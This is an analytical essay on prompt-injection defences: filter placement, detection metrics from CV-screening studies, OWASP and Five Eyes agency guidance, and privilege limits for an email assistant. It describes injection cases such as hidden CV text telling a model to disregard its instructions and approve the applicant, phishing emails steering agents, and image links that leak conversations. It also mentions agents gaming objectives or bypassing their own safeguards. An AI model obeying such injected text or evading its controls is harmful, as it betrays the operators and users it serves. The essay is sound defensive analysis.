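# What general LLM security guidance leaves open about prompt-injection filters and defences

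## What prompt injection is and what a filter is asked to do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), in which the attacker supplies text that gets the model to act on instructions its operator did not authorise. The term dates from 2022, and prompt injection now ranks first in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of security risks. Much of the general guidance recommends filtering for it. A filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, inspects text or a proposed action and then passes it, blocks it, alters it or escalates it to a person. The guidance seldom specifies which filter to use, how strictly to set it or how to test it. One difficulty is that prompt injection is less clearly defined than its name suggests.

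### How outside text becomes an instruction

An LLM application usually starts from a developer's instructions, such as "summarise this email" or "score this applicant". When someone uses the application, the software combines those instructions with the material the task needs and passes them to the model as a single text, called the prompt.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example from recruitment. A system for recruiters sends an LLM each candidate's CV with instructions to score whether it meets the employer's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in their CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve them for interview. A recruiter looking at the page wouldn't notice the text, but the model receives it with the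 rest of the CV. If the model complies, it has treated part of the candidate's data as an instruction.

The same failure can happen without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email assistant that was instructed to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. One message, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the assistant sent it. To measure this tendency, the researchers took short questions, such as what a group of crows is called, and placed each one once in the instructions and once in the data. A model that separates the two should answer ("a murder") only when the question is in the instructions. Of the questions a model answers when they are in the instructions, the separation score is the share it leaves unanswered when they are in the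 data. No model they tested scored high, but those models are now old, so the test is more useful today than its results.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the attack. In indirect prompt injection, someone with no direct access to the system places the attack in material the model will read, such as a CV, an email or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat and other systems. Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools, so their output can trigger actions such as sending an email. The victim is then often the user, who has typed nothing unusual.

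Prompt injection, as defined by Willison (2024), the developer who coined the term, depends on joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. The web note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definition. Willison complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules and requires only a person and a chatbot.

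The meaning of "prompt injection" has not settled. The security company Pillar Security points out that both OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for cases where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model, which excludes direct injection. This is a problem for buyers, because a vendor can promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which of these attacks the product addresses.

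For a filter, the important difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection is authority. A jailbreak is typically a request for something the model's maker forbids to everyone, so it tends to look bad. An injected instruction may be a request for something ordinary, like forwarding a document, that would be fine if it came from the right person.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

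David C grants that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but argues that relying on the resemblance is dangerous. Security engineers new to prompt injection tend to think they have seen it before. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language applications use to query databases, into a field on a web page. The application pastes the field's contents into a query, and the database runs the fragment as a command.

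SQL injection has a cure because a database engine handles commands, which tell it what to do, differently from values, which it stores or looks up. A developer can therefore write a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves gaps for values that are supplied separately. The engine can never interpret what an attacker types into those gaps as a command, so the developer doesn't need to recognise or foresee the attack.

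An LLM does not allow the same separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and the employer's instruction and the candidate's hidden line enter that prediction in the same way. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to prefer instructions, or try to detect injections before they reach the model. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

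The post's alternative is to think of the model as a confused deputy, an older computer-security term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. In the recruitment example, a candidate who has no power to approve candidates gets the system to do it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable", meaning that some of the risk will survive any repair. Operators should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C presents this lasting risk as a forecast, writing that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as properly as SQL injection.

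The forecast could fail if someone built the distinction into the model itself, as *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tries to do. A conventional model represents a given token by the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, so the numbers don't show whether the token came from the employer or the candidate. *ASIDE* applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for every data token, which makes the token's role readable from the first layer of the network, though the model still has to learn to act on it. Averaged across models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Some attacks therefore still succeed, whereas a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

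### Whether training can stand in for a boundary

A stronger reply is that a model doesn't need a hard boundary if training makes it favour authorised instructions reliably enough. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy that ranks system messages above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. The model is meant to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to keep to this ranking against an attacking model that kept revising its attempts. GPT-5-Mini's score on a fixed, internal set of injections aimed at agents rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00.

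Guo and colleagues then paid 127 remote workers, with bounties for success, to refine attacks against the same model. The workers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training, and on 7.1% when a second check examined the model's answers. The two tests differ in their tasks as well as in the attackers' persistence, because the workers attacked simple rule-keeping tasks, such as protecting a PIN, rather than agents with access to email. Even so, a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks evidently does not establish a security boundary.

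Models also differ widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions of different rank. On average, models followed the higher-ranked instruction 84.6% of the time when a user's request conflicted with the system's rules, but 69.6% when text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's request, as happens in indirect injection. On those tool conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the higher-ranked instruction every time and Qwen 3 235B-A22B did so 5.4% of the time. Choosing a model is therefore a major security decision, which an operator makes before buying any filter. The benchmark uses prewritten templates, though, so the 100% result warrants the same caution as OpenAI's 1.00.

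The reply is right about frequency but doesn't answer the point about guarantees. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI, which has as much reason as anyone to argue otherwise, as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The case for a filter is that it makes another attempt at a judgement the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Where a filter can sit

An operator can put a filter at any of four points, and what it has to judge changes from one to the next.

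A filter that checks what the user types can catch direct injections and jailbreak attempts but not indirect injections, because in those the user's own message is innocent, such as a request to summarise the morning's email.

A filter on retrieved material checks emails, web pages or CVs before the model reads them, because indirect injection enters through such material. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this approach "AI firewalling" and reports that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, which have come to resemble the way con artists manipulate people. One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI read like a routine follow-up on staffing matters, and it worked in half of the tests. OpenAI compares the filter's task to detecting a lie. The task is difficult because the filter can lack context. For example, whether a request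 to pass on an employee's details is an attack depends on who sent it and what the employer has arranged, and the filter may not have that information.

A filter on output examines what the model has produced. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a monitor read the whole conversation and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answer respected the hierarchy. Such a check can catch a forbidden answer without recognising the wording of the attack that produced it. However, an agent may already have called several tools by the time it writes its answer.

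A filter on proposed actions checks what an agent is about to do. ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism, for example, is designed to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Whether information would go to a third party is a much narrower question than whether a text is malicious, so it is easier to answer. But the check covers only the kinds of harm its designers had in mind. It would not help the recruiter, whose manipulated system sends no data anywhere and returns a score that is too high. A filter on the output would also struggle to catch this, because an inflated score looks like any other score.

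### How to count what a filter catches

CVs also supply some of the few real counts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment-software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. To compare existing detectors, they assembled 10,000 CVs with the same 1% share. One of the detectors, PromptArmor, asks an LLM whether a text contains an injection. Its published scores imply these counts:

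| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVs with a hidden injection | 7 | 93 | 100 |
| CVs without one | 5 | 9,895 | 9,900 |
| Total | 12 | 9,988 | 10,000 |

The catch rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 7 of 100, or 7%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 5 of 9,900, or about 0.05%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, here 7 of 12, or 58%.

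Precision depends on how common attacks are. The same filter, with the same two error rates, would have a precision of about 99% if there were equal numbers of injected and clean CVs. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. PromptArmor classified 99% of the CVs correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would have done as well. A high catch rate also doesn't mean much alone. Another detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100 injected CVs but also flagged more than nine thousand clean ones, giving it a precision of 0.9%.

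The 7% depends partly on what counts as an attack. More than 90% of the hidden injections that Zhang and colleagues found contain no instruction. They are lists of skills, invented experience and similar text meant to sway keyword matching, which applicants were already hiding in CVs in 2019, before LLM screening was common. If prompt injection means unauthorised instructions, most of these CVs don't contain it, and much of what PromptArmor missed was text it was not built to detect. Both of the researchers' own detectors had flagged all 100 test cases, so the test also omits any injection that either detector missed.

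Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal. Measuring it requires running the whole system, so it can't be calculated from a table of flagged and passed texts. The rate depends heavily on whether attacks or tasks are counted. Guo and colleagues report a rate of 11.7% per task, after an average of 52 attempts on each, but the rate per attempt is 0.4%.

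A filter that blocks most attack texts does not necessarily prevent most harm, and an attack that gets past it may achieve nothing, because the model ignores it or a later check stops the action. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested a screening pipeline on 104 synthetic CVs and compared the decision on each injected CV with the decision on the same CV without the injection. The detector caught 94.4% of the injected CVs and raised no false alarms. But when the pipeline relied only on its text-cleaning filters, 16.7% of the attacks still succeeded, meaning that the screening model followed the injected instructions or the applicant's result improved. These figures are weak evidence, since this is a small study by one author and the "model" was a simple simulation, but the paired comparison is the right way to measure harm.

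Nobody has tested whether the hidden text in the real CVs changed hiring outcomes. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the researchers chose not to do so on ethical grounds. Some applicants may have used a template that already contained the text without knowing it was there.

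## What the general guidance says about filtering

Suppose a company gives its customer-service team an assistant that can read incoming email, search the mailbox, look up orders and send replies. Anyone with the address can email it. Security guidance uses similar systems as examples. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* cites a catalogued vulnerability in an email assistant that let attackers access sensitive information and manipulate the content of emails. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, warns that a phishing email could cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote that guide together.

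An operator who wants to protect the email assistant with a filter has seven decisions to take:

1. What to check: only the incoming message, or also attachments, the records the assistant looks up and the reply it writes.
2. Which kind of filter to use. The options range from a list of forbidden phrases to a classifier, which is a trained model that scores each text for how likely it is to be an attack.
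3. What threshold to set, meaning the score at or above which the classifier treats a text as an attack.
4. What happens to a flagged email.
5. How to test the filter before adopting it.
6. How to monitor the filter in use, and when to update it.
7. What the assistant may still do if the filter misses an attack.

The table compares three documents an operator might start from: the 2025 OWASP entry, the six agencies' guide and David C's NCSC post. "Specified" means the document gives a rule definite enough to apply as written to the email assistant. "Mentioned" means the document raises the matter but leaves the choice to the operator. Some marks are judgement calls.

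| Decision | OWASP, 2025 entry | Australian Cyber Security Centre | David C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check | Mentioned | Specified | Absent |
| Which kind of filter | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| What threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| What happens on a flag | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| How to test before adoption | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| How to monitor and update | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
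| What the assistant may still do | Mentioned | Specified | Specified |

### What to check and which kind of filter to use

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend security controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, including user inputs, tool calls, data preprocessing and the running of the model. For the email assistant, that covers the message, its attachments, the order records and the reply.

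Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, reports that the newest edition of the OWASP list also counts memory among the routes by which an injection can reach a model. If the assistant saves an injected instruction as a note about a customer, the instruction can affect every later session that reads the note. A filter that checks only incoming mail can catch the instruction when it arrives, but not when a later session reads it from memory.

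OWASP's 2025 entry recommends "input and output filtering" without listing the inputs to filter, though two of its attack examples suggest that the choice matters. In one, the attacker hides an instruction in an image that accompanies harmless text, and a filter that reads only text would miss it. In the other, the attacker splits an instruction between parts of a CV, so that it takes effect only when the model reads them together. A filter that checks each email separately could similarly miss an instruction split across a long thread.

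OWASP tells operators to define sensitive categories of content, write rules for identifying and handling such content, and scan for it with "semantic filters" and string-checking. A semantic filter assesses text by its meaning, while string-checking searches for particular sequences of characters. OWASP's entry names no product or model for either.

OWASP also recommends checking the model's answers with the RAG Triad. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The triad checks whether the fetched material is relevant to the question, whether that material supports the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. OWASP suggests that poor results can reveal a malicious output. In the email case, the triad would probably help with only some attacks. A reply that starts listing another customer's orders doesn't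 address what the customer asked, so it should score badly. But if a fraudulent email states false bank details and the assistant repeats them in a summary, the email does support the summary, and the check would find nothing wrong.

The six agencies' main instruction on filtering is to "integrate prompt injection filters and semantic analysis to detect malicious instructions". It appears in a list of input controls that the agencies say can "partially mitigate" many common risks to LLM applications, though they don't estimate by how much. Elsewhere they recommend several layers of guardrails, from anomaly detection and rule-based filtering to specialised machine-learning models. Almost any combination of products on the market, including a poor one, could satisfy these recommendations.

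### The argument over deny-lists

Only David C warns against a particular kind of filter, deny-listing, which blocks content that contains wording known from earlier attacks. An instruction can be rephrased in endless ways, so an attacker can always find a version that isn't on the list and that the model will still follow.

Whether OWASP's advice to use string-checking contradicts this depends on which strings the filter looks for. Searching outgoing replies for payment-card numbers is sensible, because card numbers have a known format and the operator knows in advance that they must not leave. The check isn't complete, since a manipulated model could write the number in some other form, but it doesn't depend on guessing how the attack will be worded. Searching incoming mail for phrases typical of injections is what David C advises against, and OWASP itself describes attackers evading filters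 by encoding their instructions or mixing languages. The OWASP entry doesn't distinguish the two uses, so an operator who followed it literally could build either.

The agencies' guide also gives deny lists as an example of "hard constraints", alongside safety policies on APIs (the interfaces through which an agent calls other software). In that context, the term most naturally means lists of forbidden actions. A rule that the assistant may never delete mail holds however the attacker words the request, so David C's objection doesn't apply to it. The NCSC was one of the six agencies that wrote the guide, five months after David C's post appeared.

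Lists of forbidden actions can have gaps too. For tools, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners instead recommend an allow list, which permits only the tools and versions it names. They add that an incomplete or outdated allow list can still give an agent more access than its designers intended. If the operator of the email assistant forbids replies to known malicious addresses, the list has to be updated whenever an attacker registers a new one. Permitting replies only to the person who wrote in avoids this.

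### Thresholds and flagged emails

None of the three documents gives a threshold or a way of choosing one. A universal threshold would be of little use, because a score of 0.8 can mean different things in different classifiers. An operator could, for example, start from the number of emails that staff can review by hand. If 2,000 harmless emails arrive each day, a false-positive rate of 1% holds back about 20 of them and a rate of 0.1% about two. The operator would then choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number manageable. None of the documents recommends setting a limit on false alarms, or even measuring them.

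The guidance has more on what should follow a flag, though the advice is indirect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that systems "fail-safe by default", by which they mean that agents should stop and escalate to a human reviewer in uncertain situations. They also want organisations to prioritise reviewing high-risk incidents, including those in which a guardrail is triggered. An operator can reasonably infer that the assistant should not answer a flagged email until somebody has looked at it. The same default would apply when the filter is down and returns no score.

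The agencies also recommend graceful degradation, meaning that a system should keep some of its functions when others fail. For the mailbox, this could mean that a flagged email stops only the reply to that email, or that the assistant can still summarise the email but without its tools. Under third-party components, the guide also lists a mechanism that automatically restricts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The guide supports either stopping a single reply or stopping the whole assistant. Stopping a single reply barely affects the customer-service team, but the assistant keeps working while someone may be trying to attack it. Stopping the whole assistant lets anybody take it out of service by sending an email that looks like an attack.

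OWASP's entry tells operators to write rules for "handling" sensitive content but leaves them to decide what the rules should contain. An operator who followed this literally could block the email, delete the suspicious passage, send the email to a person, or record the event and carry on.

### Testing before adoption

OWASP recommends regular penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and simulated breaches. It says testers should treat the model as an untrusted user in order to test trust boundaries and access controls. This is a good way to test whether a manipulated assistant could get into the order database. It doesn't measure how many malicious emails the filter catches, because a tester who assumes the model is already hostile doesn't need to get past the filter.

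The six agencies do mention tests of input filters, in an item that asks for regular assessments of an *agent's* ability to bypass safeguards such as guardrails, monitors, human review and input filters. This item belongs with the guide's discussion of agents that game their objectives or behave differently under evaluation. It is concerned with an agent that works around its own controls, rather than an outsider who gets around them by email, as in the mailbox case. The results would overlap, and the agencies say organisations should use them to validate existing controls. Still, an operator could complete the assessment as written without sending the assistant any hostile emails.

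Other parts of the guide come closer to what the operator needs. The agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before deploying them, and red-teaming them, which means having people attack them to find weaknesses. They also suggest drawing test scenarios from a threat model and sampling several responses to the same prompt to show the full range of an agent's behaviour. Repetition matters because, as the agencies note, an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so an assistant that ignores an injected instruction once may follow it the next time. The guide does not describe the test set, give a number of attempts or define a passing result.

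The agencies recommend testing, but they also give good reasons not to trust a favourable result very far. They write that many evaluation methods for agents can be sensitive to minor changes in meaning and only partially capture the conditions of real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

The guidance mostly refers readers to other guidance on which attacks to prepare for. The six agencies recommend OWASP's material and MITRE ATLAS for threat modelling, but caution that both focus on LLM vulnerabilities and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's 2025 entry links to the ATLAS identifiers for direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the newer edition, describes an appendix that maps each risk to nine outside frameworks. These include ATLAS and two documents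 from the US standards institute NIST, the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1. David C aligns his steps with TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements from the European standards body ETSI. Such mappings help compliance teams report the same risk under several schemes, but they don't help anyone choose between two filters.

David C advises buyers to be suspicious of any product whose seller claims that it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer sellers who understand how their product reduces the risk. The warning is easy to apply and should eliminate some bad offers, but it won't help a buyer choose between two vendors who both describe their products modestly.

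### Monitoring and updating

David C's advice on monitoring is the most practical of the three. He suggests that operators log enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and its use of tools and APIs. He reasons that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. In the email case, an assistant that tries and fails several times in one morning to open records it has no permission to open deserves attention, even if the filter flagged none of the emails that led to the attempts.

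*Input threats*, part of OWASP's more detailed guide, the AI Exchange, also lists suspicious series of inputs among the things to monitor. Someone refining an attack by email sends many similar messages, and the series may be noticeable even when no single message is.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and using rules or a baseline of normal behaviour to trigger alerts or pauses. They concede that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs that contain much repetition and are hard to extract meaningful information from.

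All of this concerns the assistant more than the filter. To tell whether the filter is getting worse, an operator needs someone to label a sample of both passed and flagged mail, to find the attacks it missed and the harmless emails it stopped. None of the three documents mentions doing this. The agencies mention patches based on problems found in system logs, and OWASP mentions regular testing and, for jailbreaks, continuing updates to a model's training and safety mechanisms. None of the documents gives an interval for updating the filter, or advises repeating the tests when the vendor changes the classifier or the company replaces the model behind the filter.

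### What the assistant may still do

The guidance is most specific about what privileges a model should have, the decision that has least to do with filters. David C recommends that designers concentrate more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule every time, than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He takes one rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In his own example, an operator who wouldn't give a random outsider access to privileged tools shouldn't give it to a model that is reading that outsider's email.

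The rule gives clear answers for much of the customer-service mailbox. A customer is allowed to know the status of their own order, so the assistant can look it up when answering them, provided the company can confirm who the sender is. The customer isn't allowed to see anyone else's order, so the assistant can't look that up for them, whatever the email says. The rule is harder to apply when an employee forwards a stranger's email and asks the assistant to deal with it, because the text comes from two parties with very different privileges. On a cautious reading, the lower privileges apply, which would prevent the assistant from doing much of what the employee wants.

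The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners rely more on human approval. They recommend that an agent never carry out a high-impact action without it, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions are high-impact. Their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). A reply to a customer sends data out, so on a strict reading a person should approve every reply, and the assistant would only write drafts. The guide also gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions.

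The agencies go further at the start of the guide, saying that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A mailbox containing customers' names, addresses and complaints is sensitive, so an operator who took this literally would not deploy the assistant and would not face the other six decisions.

OWASP's 2025 entry covers the same ground more briefly. It recommends restricting the model's access to the minimum its work requires, keeping access tokens in the application's code, where the model can't reach them, and requiring human approval for privileged operations. It also recommends specifying the format of the model's output and checking it with deterministic code. If the assistant has to supply a reply's recipient, subject and body as separate fields, a few lines of code can block any reply addressed to someone other than the customer who wrote in.

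OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on August 3, 2026, and accounts of it suggest that this last decision has become the main one. The 2025 entry called it "unclear" whether any foolproof method of prevention exists. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, an account by a company that trains security testers, OWASP now opens its prevention advice by admitting that no reliable method exists today. Invicti quotes the new edition as telling designers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP now considers the most effective approach to be assuming that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach.

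According to HackerDNA, the new edition also includes a pre-deployment check for Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is in danger, and removing any one of them blocks the most damaging attacks. The email assistant has all three by design. It has to process untrusted content to read customers' email. Its access to other messages and orders could be removed, but it could then answer only general enquiries. Alternatively, its ability to send email could be removed.

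Removing the send button may not be enough. HackerDNA counts displaying fetched resources as external communication. In an example from OWASP's 2025 entry, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page get the model to insert an image linked to an outside address, which leaks the private conversation. A draft reply that displays such an image to an employee could leak information before the employee decides whether to send it. The operator would also have to stop drafts from loading anything from outside.

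If the company insists on automatic replies, the new edition's entry on excessive agency is more relevant than its entry on injection. Excessive agency is the risk that a system has more power to act than its task needs. One of the entry's examples, according to Respan, is an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. The recommended control for calls that need special privileges is a deterministic policy engine, which is ordinary software that rechecks the agent's request and its details at the moment of execution. Invicti adds that OWASP now divides its advice between two lists. The LLM list covers a model that serves as a component of an application, and the list for agentic applications covers a model that acts, with its own tools and memory. Both lists apply to an assistant that sends email.

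### Where the documents conflict

The documents disagree about using one model to check another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend having a second agent validate new tasks against policy before the first one executes them, and requiring several agents to agree on moderate-risk actions. David C wants the safeguards that constrain a system's actions to be deterministic and not involve an LLM. HackerDNA dismisses the second model because an attacker can manipulate it too, though its article mixes OWASP's advice with its own opinions and this may be one of them. The agencies' recommendation is easier to defend as an additional layer, because they also tell organisations not to rely on any single mechanism. If a system reads email from strangers and can send email itself, using the second agent as the only safeguard would go against both David C's advice and the rest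 of the agencies' guide.

The advice on logs is also in tension. David C suggests potentially keeping the model's full input and output, which for an email assistant amounts to a second copy of the mailbox. In the 2026 OWASP edition, as Respan describes it, logs are one of the channels through which a system can disclose sensitive information, and they need the same classification and redaction as the model's answers. But redaction can remove the passage an investigator would need to reconstruct an attack. The operator has to decide how much of each email to keep, for how long, and who may read it, which adds an eighth decision to the original seven.

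## Why risk catalogues do not name or specify filters

These gaps exist partly because risk catalogues are meant to establish which dangers matter most. The information collected for that purpose is not what an operator needs to choose a filter. OWASP's 2026 list is a good example, because OWASP changed its ranking method that year and explained the change.

### How OWASP ranks risks

OWASP based earlier editions on the judgement of practitioners, and hundreds of them still vote on which risks matter most. For the 2026 edition, the project leaders also compared the vote with incident records. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that his team gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The team then built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which (86%) contained enough detail to sort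 by type of risk.

The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this weighting because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override the practitioners. The incidents can still move an entry by a tier when they differ widely from the vote.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | How the vote and the incidents compare |
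|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

Misinformation here means a false but convincing answer that a person or another program acts on. Invicti says misinformation has the widest gap in the list, yet the incident data raised its ranking by only two places.

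OWASP presumably combines scores rather than rankings, which would let a large lead in the vote make up for a low incident score. A weighted average of the two rankings would probably not have put prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second on both, its average would be 2 and it would take first place.

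### Why the record contains so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's argument that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign the defences are working.

This is hard to reconcile with OWASP's own admission that no reliable method of prevention exists. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The claims don't contradict each other outright, because an unreliable defence can still make successful attacks rarer. But companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, and leaks rank about as high in the incident data as in the vote. OWASP would need to explain why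 such effort keeps prompt injection out of the incident data but not leaks.

Under-reporting alone could produce the same low count, even if defences had no effect. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many customers use. If a stranger's email manipulates a company's own assistant, the company may never notice, or may rewrite a prompt and tell nobody. For example, more than a hundred of the CVs that Zhang and colleagues examined could have contained an actual injected instruction, but hardly anyone would report a dishonest CV to a vulnerability database.

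New European rules may improve part of the record. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is ...*, reports that since September 11, 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team of an actively exploited vulnerability. The act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent, so it could reveal an injection flaw in a commercial email assistant but probably not in one that a company built for itself.

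The sorting may also hide some injections. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a guide to the new list on a Taiwanese technology site, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the ten risks in rings. The outer ring holds ways into a system, the middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the final harms. One attack can pass through all three. For example, an injected email might exploit an assistant's excessive permissions to leak a customer's address. If the incident report describes only the leak, or if the classifier gives each report a single label, the case may count as sensitive information disclosure rather than prompt injection.

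Practitioners may also overrate the risk. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up the list. A successful injection against one could do little damage, and criminals had easier ways to steal data. In that case, the low count would accurately reflect past risk but would be a poor guide to the risk from agents that can send email or delete files.

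Separating these explanations would require comparing incidents per deployed system at well-defended and badly defended companies. If OWASP is right, the badly defended companies should have many more. A collection of incident reports can't show this, because it leaves out the systems where nothing happened. Under-reporting and labelling seem more likely to explain most of the gap, since both would shrink the count even if the defences achieved nothing. Neither would mean that the voters were wrong to put injection first, but the incident data don't support that ranking.

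### Why a ranking of risks does not rank countermeasures

An operator could not tell which filter to buy even from a perfect incident record. Suppose a company expects injections to cost it £100,000 a year, and a filter costs £20,000 a year to run. The filter is worth buying if it prevents more than a fifth of the loss. The catalogue's process helps the company estimate the expected loss, by suggesting how serious the risk is, but not the fraction that the filter would prevent. Voters judge which risks matter without evaluating products. Incident reports describe attacks that succeeded, and attacks that a filter stops usually go unreported.

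An operator who prioritises countermeasures by the order of the list could go wrong. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth place to tenth. Patel told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". OWASP also widened the entry to cover programs that automatically fetch the links in a model's answer, the weakness that could let the email assistant's drafts leak data. The assistant's operator therefore has as much reason as before to check its output.

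Eric comes closer to comparing countermeasures by counting how often they recur. In six of the ten entries, the main mitigations amount to giving the model few privileges, checking authorisation outside the model, and validating data at the point of use. The count shows how widely these measures apply, but not how much harm each prevents. Even a filter that recognised every injection would score low, because it addresses mainly one entry.

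### Reasons for staying general

OWASP gives vendor neutrality as a reason for not naming products. The project page for its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable requirements, says that the standard is "not a tool recommendation list" and that OWASP does not endorse specific products or frameworks in it. An early version of the preface, which survives in a partly translated Japanese edition as *序文*, says the standard specifies what to verify, not which product to use.

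NIST's stated reason is that organisations differ. It is developing control overlays for AI systems, which are selections from its general catalogue of security controls, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST explains in its FAQ that an overlay lets an organisation fit the controls to its own technology, mission and operating environment. The overlays are voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

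Both reasons are good, but they don't justify everything the guidance leaves out. OWASP could stay neutral by naming no products and still describe how to test a filter. Differences between organisations are a reason not to set one threshold for everyone, but NIST could explain how an organisation should choose its own.

Two more reasons are plausible, although neither OWASP nor NIST states them. One is that filters can change faster than the catalogues are updated. The 2025 edition of the OWASP list is dated November 18, 2024, and its successor appeared more than twenty months later. A vendor could replace the model behind its filter several times in that period, so a recommendation would soon be out of date. OWASP's website was also slow to reflect the new edition. On August 12, 2026, more than a week after its release, Eric found that the landing page still presented the 2025 list as the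 latest.

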